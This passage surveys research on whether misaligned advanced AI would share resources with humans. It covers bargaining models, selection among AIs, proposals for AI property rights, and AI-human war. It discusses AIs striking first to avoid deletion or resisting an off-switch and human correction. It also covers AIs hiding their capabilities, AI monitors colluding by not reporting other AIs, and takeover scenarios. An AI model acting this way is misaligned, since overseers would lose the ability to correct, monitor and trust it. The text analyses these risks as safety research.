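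An earlier experiment with older models also found that the weaker side lost out. In *The Automated but Risky Game*, Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2025) had agents haggle over real products such as cars and electronics. Weak sellers accepted 7 to 14 percent less from strong buyers than strong sellers did, and weak buyers paid strong sellers 1 to 2 percent more than strong buyers did.

The weaker models did worse but still got a substantial part of the gains. That is moderately encouraging, but the rules of Liang and Xu's test protected them. Both sides got nothing if they failed to agree, and neither could seize the other's goods or do without a partner. Mohseni worries about what happens when the stronger side can seize goods and do without a partner.

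The experiments also suggest that bargaining may protect weak parties less than the theory assumes, since the theory has nobody signing a deal that is worse for them than no deal. When Liang and Xu had the least capable models bargain with copies of themselves, 19 percent of negotiations ended in a contract that lost money for one side, although both sides had been instructed to refuse such contracts. The most capable models never signed such a contract. Humans bargaining with a superintelligence might likewise misjudge the consequences of the terms they accept.

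### How much concern would be enough

Once the AI is fully independent and humans can't hurt it, its only remaining reason to accommodate them is concern for their welfare. Mohseni calls this concern alignment and measures it with a number *α* between 0 and 1. The AI gives weight *α* to human welfare and 1 − *α* to its own goal.

Human welfare in his model is 1 − *e*^(−*hx*), where *x* is the share of resources humans have and *h* is how productively they use them. Before AI, humans have everything and *h* is 1, so their baseline welfare is 1 − 1/*e*, or about 0.63. If AI makes them ten times as productive, they can reach the same welfare with a tenth of the resources, and in general they need a share of 1/*h*.

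By leaving them that share, the AI gives up *κ*/*h* of its goal and gains 0.63 of human welfare. This is worthwhile only if 0.63*α* is greater than (1 − *α*)*κ*/*h*, which means that

*α* > (*κ*/*h*) / (*κ*/*h* + 0.63).

The middle column of the table applies this to an AI with a capability of 1,000. The last column is for the case where the weight of the AI's goal does not grow with its capability, so *κ* stays at 1.

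| Human productivity (*h*) | Share humans need | Least concern needed, *κ* = 1,000 | Least concern needed, *κ* = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10% | 0.99 | 0.14 |
| 100 | 1% | 0.94 | 0.016 |
| 1,000 | 0.1% | 0.61 | 0.0016 |

These are minimums, and the 0.61 would rise to 0.73 if the AI had all the bargaining power. Mohseni cautions that the numbers depend on the units used to measure each side's welfare, so 0.99 doesn't mean "99 percent aligned" in any absolute sense.

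The dispute over whether an AI would sacrifice little by accommodating humans depends on the last two columns. Even if humans need only a thousandth of the resources, an AI whose goal is insatiable in Mohseni's sense must care a great deal about humans to give up that share. Very slight concern is enough if the AI measures outcomes as shares of what it could achieve, or has a goal it can largely satisfy. When Mohseni reran his 16,384 combinations under each assumption, about 42 percent required an *α* of at least 0.9 if the AI's stakes grew with its capability, and none did if the stakes stayed fixed.

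Growth can help even when the AI's stakes rise. Mohseni grants that if human productivity increases as fast as the AI's capability, *κ*/*h* stays constant and the concern required never gets close to 1. He doubts human productivity can keep up, since people will always need some land, food and energy. If *h* stopped at 1,000 and *κ* rose to a million, the minimum concern required would rise from 0.61 to more than 0.999.

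Growth through expansion into space, by contrast, doesn't change the ratio between *κ* and *h*. If the AI gained access to a thousand times as many resources, it could achieve a thousand times as much, so *κ* would rise a thousandfold. Humans would need only a thousandth of their former share, so *h* would rise a thousandfold too. An AI that values every paperclip equally would give up exactly as many by leaving Earth alone as before, and would need just as much concern to do so.

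### Hunter-gatherers and wild animals

In a comment under his essay *Consider granting AIs freedom* (Barnett, 2024), Matthew Barnett argues that humans might become safer as they lose influence. As a group loses power it becomes easier to harm, he writes, but harming it also becomes less important. Hunter-gatherers, for example, almost never get in the way of anyone else's plans today. If they ran the major governments, people who disliked their policies would have a reason to oppose them.

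This answers one part of Soares's argument, that an AI would want to get rid of humans because they could build a rival. Humans too weak to do that would not be worth attacking as competitors. But people have usually displaced hunter-gatherers for their land, and even a group that threatens no one can have land worth taking. Barnett's argument therefore fits North Sentinel Island much better than Halmahera, where hunter-gatherers live above valuable nickel.

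Barnett anticipates a similar objection, that humans might end up like the wild animals people kill by clearing forests. He gives three reasons to expect otherwise. Humans can negotiate and organize, which should make it easier to fit them into the AIs' society. AIs might also adopt a norm against harming less capable agents, because newer AIs could one day outclass them, much as people who protect the elderly expect to grow old. And humans might keep up by enhancing themselves or uploading their minds.

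The second reason is the most interesting because it doesn't require AIs to care about humans. But it depends on AIs expecting to be overtaken, and an AI that controlled its own successors might not expect that. The AIs could also adopt a norm that protected only other AIs.

A commenter on the essay objected that AIs with no concern for humans could all gain by agreeing to take what humans own. Humans might pay them not to, but the price would rise as humans became less useful and less dangerous. Eventually the AIs might offer a painless death to anyone who didn't resist, and even that would leave both sides better off than a fight. Barnett replied that extortion probably wouldn't leave humans worse off than if AIs had never existed, since AIs would create so much wealth, but acknowledged he hadn't fully defended this view.

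Mohseni agrees with Barnett that the AI has little reason to harm humans if they care only about what they consume and the AI's goal is bounded. But humans may also want to be able to correct the AI, which threatens its goal however little they consume. The more effective their oversight is, the more the AI has to care about humans to accept it. Suppose the AI expects to achieve 80 percent of its goal, humans with full control would have a 50 percent chance of changing that goal, and control makes up a fifth of what humans care about. The AI then needs an *α* of at least 0.67 to let them keep control. If they had only a 10 percent chance of changing its goal, an *α* of 0.29 could be enough.

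### Selection among AIs

So far the AI has been a single agent with fixed values. In practice there may be many AIs, and those that keep more resources may spread faster. Mohseni compares AIs that leave humans a share *x* of their resources with AIs that leave them nothing. Monitors catch an AI that doesn't share with probability *q*, and it loses a fraction *σ* of its resources if caught. It keeps 1 − *σq* on average, while an AI that shares keeps 1 − *x*. AIs that leave humans nothing therefore spread faster whenever *σq* is less than *x*.

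If generous AIs leave 10 percent, and monitors catch one selfish AI in ten and take half of what it has, the expected penalty is only 5 percent, so the selfish AIs spread. Mohseni counts any loss as a penalty, including developers retiring a model or customers abandoning it.

Monitoring is less reliable if the monitors are themselves AIs from the same population, because selfish monitors won't report selfish AIs. Suppose the expected penalty would be 20 percent if all the monitors were honest, and generous AIs leave humans 10 percent. Selfish AIs then die out if they start as less than half of the population and take over if they start as more than half.

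Humans are safer if AIs need to leave them only a small share of their resources. If that share were a billionth, an expected penalty of a billionth of the AIs' resources would be enough to offset the gain from taking it. Even without a penalty, selection for selfish AIs would be extremely slow. In Mohseni's equation, selfish AIs that start with 1 percent of all AI resources reach half after about 66 doublings if generous AIs leave humans 10 percent, but only after about 6,600 if they leave 0.1 percent. Going from humanity's present energy use to the Sun's total output takes only 44 doublings. Selection is therefore most dangerous early on, when humans need a large share of what AIs have, though it could continue after growth ended if AIs kept taking resources from one another.

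Even a population in which every AI cares about humans may not be stable, because each would rather let another do the giving. Mohseni shows that in equilibrium an AI gives only if every AI that cares more has already given everything it has. This is the free-rider problem that Forethought describes, with the added difficulty that the most caring AIs grow more slowly than the rest because they give.

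Chassang (2026), in *Interactive Alignment*, simulated this kind of selection with language-model agents that run farms. Each agent grows hops or barley, trades with a farmer of the other crop to make beer, and decides how much beer to send to humans and how much to invest in acquiring more farms. The agents follow short written constitutions, which they revise after every round. One population started with a rule to send humans at least half the beer. The rule soon disappeared because farms that kept more beer expanded faster.

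The rule lasted longer when agents also refused to trade with selfish farms. It lasted longer still when they refused to trade with anyone less strict than themselves, but then the collapse was steeper once selfish farms had become established. Strict agents in a minority have few trading partners, and they still give away beer. Of the constitutions Chassang studied, the most durable required agents to share with humans and shun others only while enough of the population did the same. It also kept sharing at the highest level, but it allows agents to stop providing for humans whenever sharers are outnumbered.

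Giving away half of its output severely handicaps an agent, so selection against giving should be much weaker among AIs that could satisfy humans with a tiny share. Chassang also let every agent read its partner's constitution before trading, but a selfish AI that could hide its intentions would escape the boycott. Mohseni argues that capable AIs may have good reason to hide things from humans as well. Even an AI that cared about humans might pretend to be weaker than it was if they would halt any AI they knew to be highly capable.

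## Proposals to bind AIs and humans through property and contract

The farm agents in Chassang's simulation could rewrite their own rules, and the rule that made them share with humans soon disappeared. A law is harder for any one agent to rewrite, because courts and police enforce it on everyone. Several writers have therefore suggested that property and contract law could keep humans and AIs at peace, even if the AIs did not care about human welfare.

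### Salib and Goldstein's case for AI rights

In *AI Rights for Human Safety* (2026), the law professor Peter Salib and the philosopher Simon Goldstein propose letting AIs own property, make contracts and sue people who harm them, as corporations already can.

The proposal concerns AIs roughly as capable as humans but with different goals. Under current law, the company that made such an AI owns it and may delete or retrain it at will. The company has good reason to do so if a different AI would serve it better. An AI that foresaw this would have a reason to strike first, and the threat of legal punishment would not deter it because it already expects to be switched off.

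Salib and Goldstein model this as a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each side does better by attacking, no matter what the other does, although both would be better off at peace. They count any attempt to permanently disable the other side as an attack, including shutting the AI down.

| | Humans attack | Humans leave the AI alone |
|---|---|---|
| AI attacks | 1,000 each | AI 5,000, humans 0 |
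| AI leaves humans alone | AI 0, humans 5,000 | 3,000 each |

A promise of peace between humans and AIs would solve the problem if either side could rely on it. But no court could enforce the promise, because a successful attack would leave no one to sue the attacker.

By itself, a right against deletion might help a little. Humans could still make the AI work for them, and in one version of the model the AI then gets 1,500 and humans get 3,500. The AI prefers that to the 1,000 it would get from a mutual fight, and humans prefer it to the 3,000 they would get by leaving the AI alone. But satisfying both requires at least 4,000 to share, so the arrangement would fail if a one-sided attack were worth 3,999 instead of 5,000. Humans also give something up every day they honor the right, so an AI would expect them to take it back.

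Contracts are different because both sides gain from them. An AI might design a vaccine in return for computing time, and a court could enforce a deal of that size. In the model, each side gains 3 from every trade, so after 1,667 trades each has gained 5,001, more than it could have gained by a surprise attack.

### Whether small trades add up to peace

Salib and Goldstein ignore discounting, saying in a footnote that including it would generally just mean more trades were needed. That is true only if the trades come quickly enough. For a party that discounts the future by 3 percent a year, 50 trades a year forever are worth about 5,080 today, but 40 trades a year forever are worth only about 4,060, so trading for longer can't bring the total to 5,000. Since Salib and Goldstein imagine billions of contracts, this condition may not be hard to meet.

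A more serious difficulty is the assumption that the prize for attacking stays at 5,000 however long the two sides have been trading. In practice, trade would make humans richer, and an attacker could take what they had saved. Humans earn 150 a year from 50 trades. If they saved all of it, a surprise attack would be worth 5,150 after one year, while the AI's future trade would still be worth about 5,080. Peace lasts only if the value of future trade grows about as fast as the wealth an attacker could take.

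Even when peace has the highest payoff, each side has to trust the other to keep it. If humans are going to attack, the AI does better by attacking too. Let *V* be the value of lasting peace to the AI, and *q* the probability it assigns to humans keeping the peace. Trading is worth *qV*, and attacking is worth 5,000*q* + 1,000(1 − *q*), so the AI prefers to trade if *q* is greater than 1,000 / (*V* − 4,000).

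| Value of peace to each side | Trust needed |
|---|---|
| 5,001 | 99.9% |
| 6,000 | 50% |
| 10,000 | 17% |
| 100,000 | 1% |

Peace first becomes the better outcome at 1,667 trades, but at that number the AI would need to be almost certain that humans intend to cooperate. Salib and Goldstein think that granting AIs rights would itself help by signaling that intention.

They also cite evidence that trade reduces violence between people. Indian cities with a long history of trade between Hindus and Muslims have had less religious conflict. In an experiment, Israelis given the chance to trade Israeli and Palestinian stocks became more likely to vote for peace. This evidence supports the general idea, but none of these groups could replace its trading partners with machines.

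### AIs that need nothing from humans

Salib and Goldstein accept that their argument fails for the most capable AIs, which might need nothing from humans and risk nothing by attacking them. If the first AIs that humans consider for rights are that powerful, they write, "We are dead either way." Like Smith, they also make an exception for energy, because even a less powerful AI that was short of it would have a strong incentive to seize the world's power supply and let people starve.

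Rights might help an AI become that powerful, since it could spend its earnings on weapons or on improving itself. Salib and Goldstein would therefore deny AIs any right to privacy, to copy themselves or to improve their own abilities without oversight. Fines could enforce these limits, because an AI with property has something to lose.

One argument for granting AIs rights is that a fight between humans and AIs is nearly certain without them, and at worst rights would delay it. But delay can hurt the side that is growing relatively weaker, as it hurt the Sioux after 1868. Suppose humans have an even chance of surviving a fight now and no chance of surviving one later. Granting rights then improves their odds only if doing so has a better than even chance of bringing a lasting peace.

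### Why the two sides might fight anyway

Goldstein examines the risk of war in more detail in *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* (2025). In his model, as in the land-treaty example, both sides usually prefer a deal to a war but may fight if they disagree about who would win.

Suppose a war would destroy 20 percent of all resources. If each side thinks it has a 70 percent chance of winning, each expects to get 56 percent of the original resources by fighting, and no division can give both that much. Bargaining fails when the two sides' estimates of their own chances add up to more than 125 percent.

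Goldstein thinks humans and AIs are especially likely to disagree about who would win a war between them. A multiple-choice test score is poor evidence of an AI's chance of winning, and there are no past wars between humans and AIs to learn from. Biological weapons would not hurt an AI, and nobody knows how well other weapons would work against one. Humans may also be overconfident because they expect machines to stay obedient, and both sides have reasons to bluff.

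Even with perfect information, humans and AIs would face the commitment problem. AIs may improve suddenly, leaving little time to adjust the terms of an agreement. Some of the terms would themselves shift power. Accepting an off-switch would weaken an AI in every later negotiation, and letting it improve itself would weaken humans. It is hard to find a compromise on either point that both sides could expect to last.

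A war between humans and AIs might be harder to contain than a war between humans. Human armies have sometimes spared each other's cities and civilians because each side had its own to protect. AIs may have no civilians, and their data centers may be inside human cities. Goldstein suggests creating some symmetry, for instance by giving AIs a territory such as Antarctica. He also recommends better tests of what AIs can do and a cap on how fast their abilities grow.

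These remedies are for AIs of roughly human ability. Goldstein sets aside much stronger AIs because the bargaining model explains little about a party that can win while losing almost nothing. He compares such AIs to people who step on anthills.

### How much humans could get in a settlement

Barnett, who now works at a company that builds training environments for AIs, is more optimistic. He argues that an AI with different goals would probably negotiate with humans because war would leave both sides worse off than a deal. In his view, rational parties fight only when they are uncertain about each other's strength, can't make binding commitments or want something they can't divide, and he sees no good reason to expect any of these conditions to hold between humans and advanced AIs. Goldstein expects both uncertainty about strength and an inability to make binding commitments. An AI could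 reduce the uncertainty by demonstrating its abilities, but a convincing demonstration might do serious harm or give away a military advantage.

Even if Barnett is right that the two sides would settle, the terms could be terrible for humans, because an AI would concede no more than it expected to lose by trying to exterminate them. If *p* is the AI's chance of winning a war and *d* is the share of all resources that the war would destroy, humans can get at most 1 − *p*(1 − *d*) of those resources.

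| AI's chance of winning | Share destroyed by war | Most humans could get |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 20% | 60% |
| 90% | 20% | 28% |
| 99% | 5% | 6% |
| 99.9% | 1% | 1.1% |
| 100% | 0.1% | 0.1% |

While the AI is confined to Earth, people would need about 40 percent of the land for food and housing, which is more than they could bargain for in every row of the table but the first. Later they might need less than a billionth of what the AI owned, so even a tiny chance of doing serious damage could be enough to bargain for that share. But Christiano puts that chance at less than one in a billion once AIs are well established.

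Humans could try to increase what an AI would lose in a war. Salib and Goldstein suggest a system that would cripple the production of advanced AI chips in an emergency, which would hurt AIs much more than people. Its value in a negotiation would depend on how likely it was to survive the start of a war. If it could destroy 10 percent of the AI's resources, but the AI had a 90 percent chance of disabling it first, humans could demand only about an extra 1 percent of those resources.

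Barnett has estimated about a 5 percent chance that misaligned AI directly causes human extinction, assuming transformative AI arrives this century. Someone could accept that estimate and still expect a settlement that leaves most people worse off than they are now.

### Hanson's case for law over values

The economist Robin Hanson thinks people worry too much about whether AIs will share human values. In *Prefer Law To Values* (2009), he compares living among vastly more capable robots to choosing a country to retire in. Retirees have few skills to sell, so they mostly care whether the locals will respect their property. He argues that if robots used the same law with humans as among themselves, people could live comfortably on their investments in a very rich world, however strange it became.

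In *Might law save us from uncaring AI*, Katja Grace explains that she had expected law to protect people only while AIs were about as weak as humans, but later changed her mind somewhat. A strong party acting alone would rob a weak one whenever it gained more from robbery than from trade. Law changes this calculation if AIs need their property to be secure from one another and fear that robbing humans would undermine that security.

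Suppose humans own a billionth of the world's wealth, and AIs would lose half of theirs if their legal system collapsed. Taking the humans' property would then lose the AIs more than they gain, on average, if it had more than a two-in-a-billion chance of causing that collapse. The AIs' fear of one another would protect the humans, even if the AIs neither cared about humans nor feared them. Growth strengthens this protection, because the AIs have more to lose as they get richer, and the human share they could steal becomes a smaller part of the total.

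The argument works only if robbing humans would make other AIs feel less safe. Strong groups have often taken property from weaker ones without making their own members feel less safe. American courts protected settlers' title to land that the government had taken from Native nations. The British Parliament compensated slave owners to avoid setting a precedent against private property, but its members did not think that leaving the slaves unpaid set one. In both cases the strong group had a clear idea of whose property counted, and the difference between a human and an AI would be at least as easy to see.

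Hanson's retirees are also protected because they can vote and because the workers around them expect to grow old, whereas AIs would not expect to become human. Salib and Goldstein observe that foreign companies hold on to their property in countries where they have no vote, because a government that taxed them too heavily would lose their business. Humans could count on this protection only while AIs wanted to trade with them.

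Hanson offers a partial answer to this difficulty in *Seek Peace, Not Values*. He recommends that humans and robots live intermingled, rely on the same institutions to keep the peace and emphasize their differences less, so that many alliances include both. For instance, if humans and AIs owned the same companies, an attack on human shareholders might alarm their AI partners. This seems worth trying, though AIs that could identify every human shareholder might use some of the proceeds to pay the AI partners not to object. Enforcement would also be a problem because, as Mohseni points out, AI monitors may not report other AIs.

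A single AI in control of everything would not need property law. A group of AIs might not need it either if they could read one another's code and make reliable promises without courts.

People could also end up much worse off with AIs that only obey the law than with AIs that share their values. *How do you tell what a superhuman AI's values are?* compares the gains from trading with the world economy to those from "the world economy's most heartfelt wish being to please you". Hanson could reply that nobody knows how to make AIs want to please us. But even perfectly secure property rights would do little for people who own almost nothing.

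### States that no longer need their people

Hanson's retirees rely on a government to enforce the law. Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and colleagues argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) that governments have served their people partly because they needed them to pay taxes, staff offices and fill armies. A government that mistreats its people too badly risks strikes, lost revenue and soldiers who refuse to fire on a crowd.

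If AIs did this work, a state could collect its revenue from automated companies and police its streets with machines. People could lose influence without anyone seizing power. Companies and governments could each replace workers for ordinary competitive reasons, and fewer of the people in charge would then need to listen to voters. Kulveit and colleagues add that the losses could reinforce one another, for example if companies that no longer employed people used their wealth to shape the law.

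Oil states are a rough comparison, because a government that lives on oil revenue needs less from its taxpayers. Many have been autocratic, but Norway was already a democracy when it found oil and has remained one. Good institutions can therefore outlast some of the conditions that produced them. But Norway still needs its teachers, engineers and soldiers, so it doesn't show what would happen to a government that needed nobody.

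Salib and Goldstein's proposal has the same problem. Courts that could make an AI honor its contracts today might not do so if the state depended on AIs for its income and police.

### Satisfying cheap AI preferences

For now humans are the stronger party, and they could give some AIs what they want at little expense. Redwood Research's *The case for satiating cheaply-satisfied AI preferences* (2026) proposes that developers do so, as long as they don't catch the AI behaving dangerously. For example, an AI trained to earn high scores might want a high score for its own sake. Developers could give it one, even without using the score to change the model they deploy. If the AI wanted them to compute a training update from every answer, that would add about 70 percent to the cost of running it.

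The essay compares giving an AI the high score it wants to feeding people. Hunger doesn't make anyone wicked, but almost anybody would lie or steal to avoid starving. An AI that already had its high score would gain less by deceiving or overthrowing its developers. It might also do better safety research, where humans can't easily check the results and an AI eager for a good score has a reason to cut corners. Other expected benefits are that AIs would be more willing to reveal unintended preferences and to trust later offers. The essay also mentions a possible moral obligation to AIs, but it doesn't estimate how large any of the benefits would be.

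Developers would offer the AI a choice between a guaranteed reward and, say, a 99 percent chance of whatever inexpensive thing it wanted most, then adjust the reward until the AI was roughly indifferent. An AI that wants only inexpensive things should then attempt a takeover only if its chance of success is greater than 0.99 times its confidence that the developers will deliver the reward. That threshold is about 89 percent if the AI is 90 percent confident, but only about 50 percent if it is 50 percent confident, so the developers' reputation for keeping promises matters a great deal.

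An early trial shows how hard it may be to learn what an AI wants. The essay's author explained the plan to Claude Opus 4.6 and twice offered it such a choice. Both times it denied having hidden preferences of this kind, though once it picked a $50 donation to charity, which the author made. The model may have been right about itself, or it may have thought that admitting to such preferences would look bad.

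Satisfying an AI's modest wishes could also backfire. If nine-tenths of its unintended motivation is a desire for high scores and the rest is a desire for power, satisfying the first leaves it free to concentrate on the second. The essay concludes that the plan is probably a bad idea for such an AI. The plan might also make a harmless AI lazier, although extra training might fix this.

Unlike Salib and Goldstein's proposal, this one doesn't let AIs accumulate their own wealth, so it does less to help them become stronger than humans. But Redwood Research concedes that it will not work indefinitely. AIs vastly more powerful than humanity would still pose a high risk of taking control, even if their unintended wishes were easy to satisfy. An AI that is sure of winning can guarantee its own high scores by taking over instead of depending on humans to provide them.
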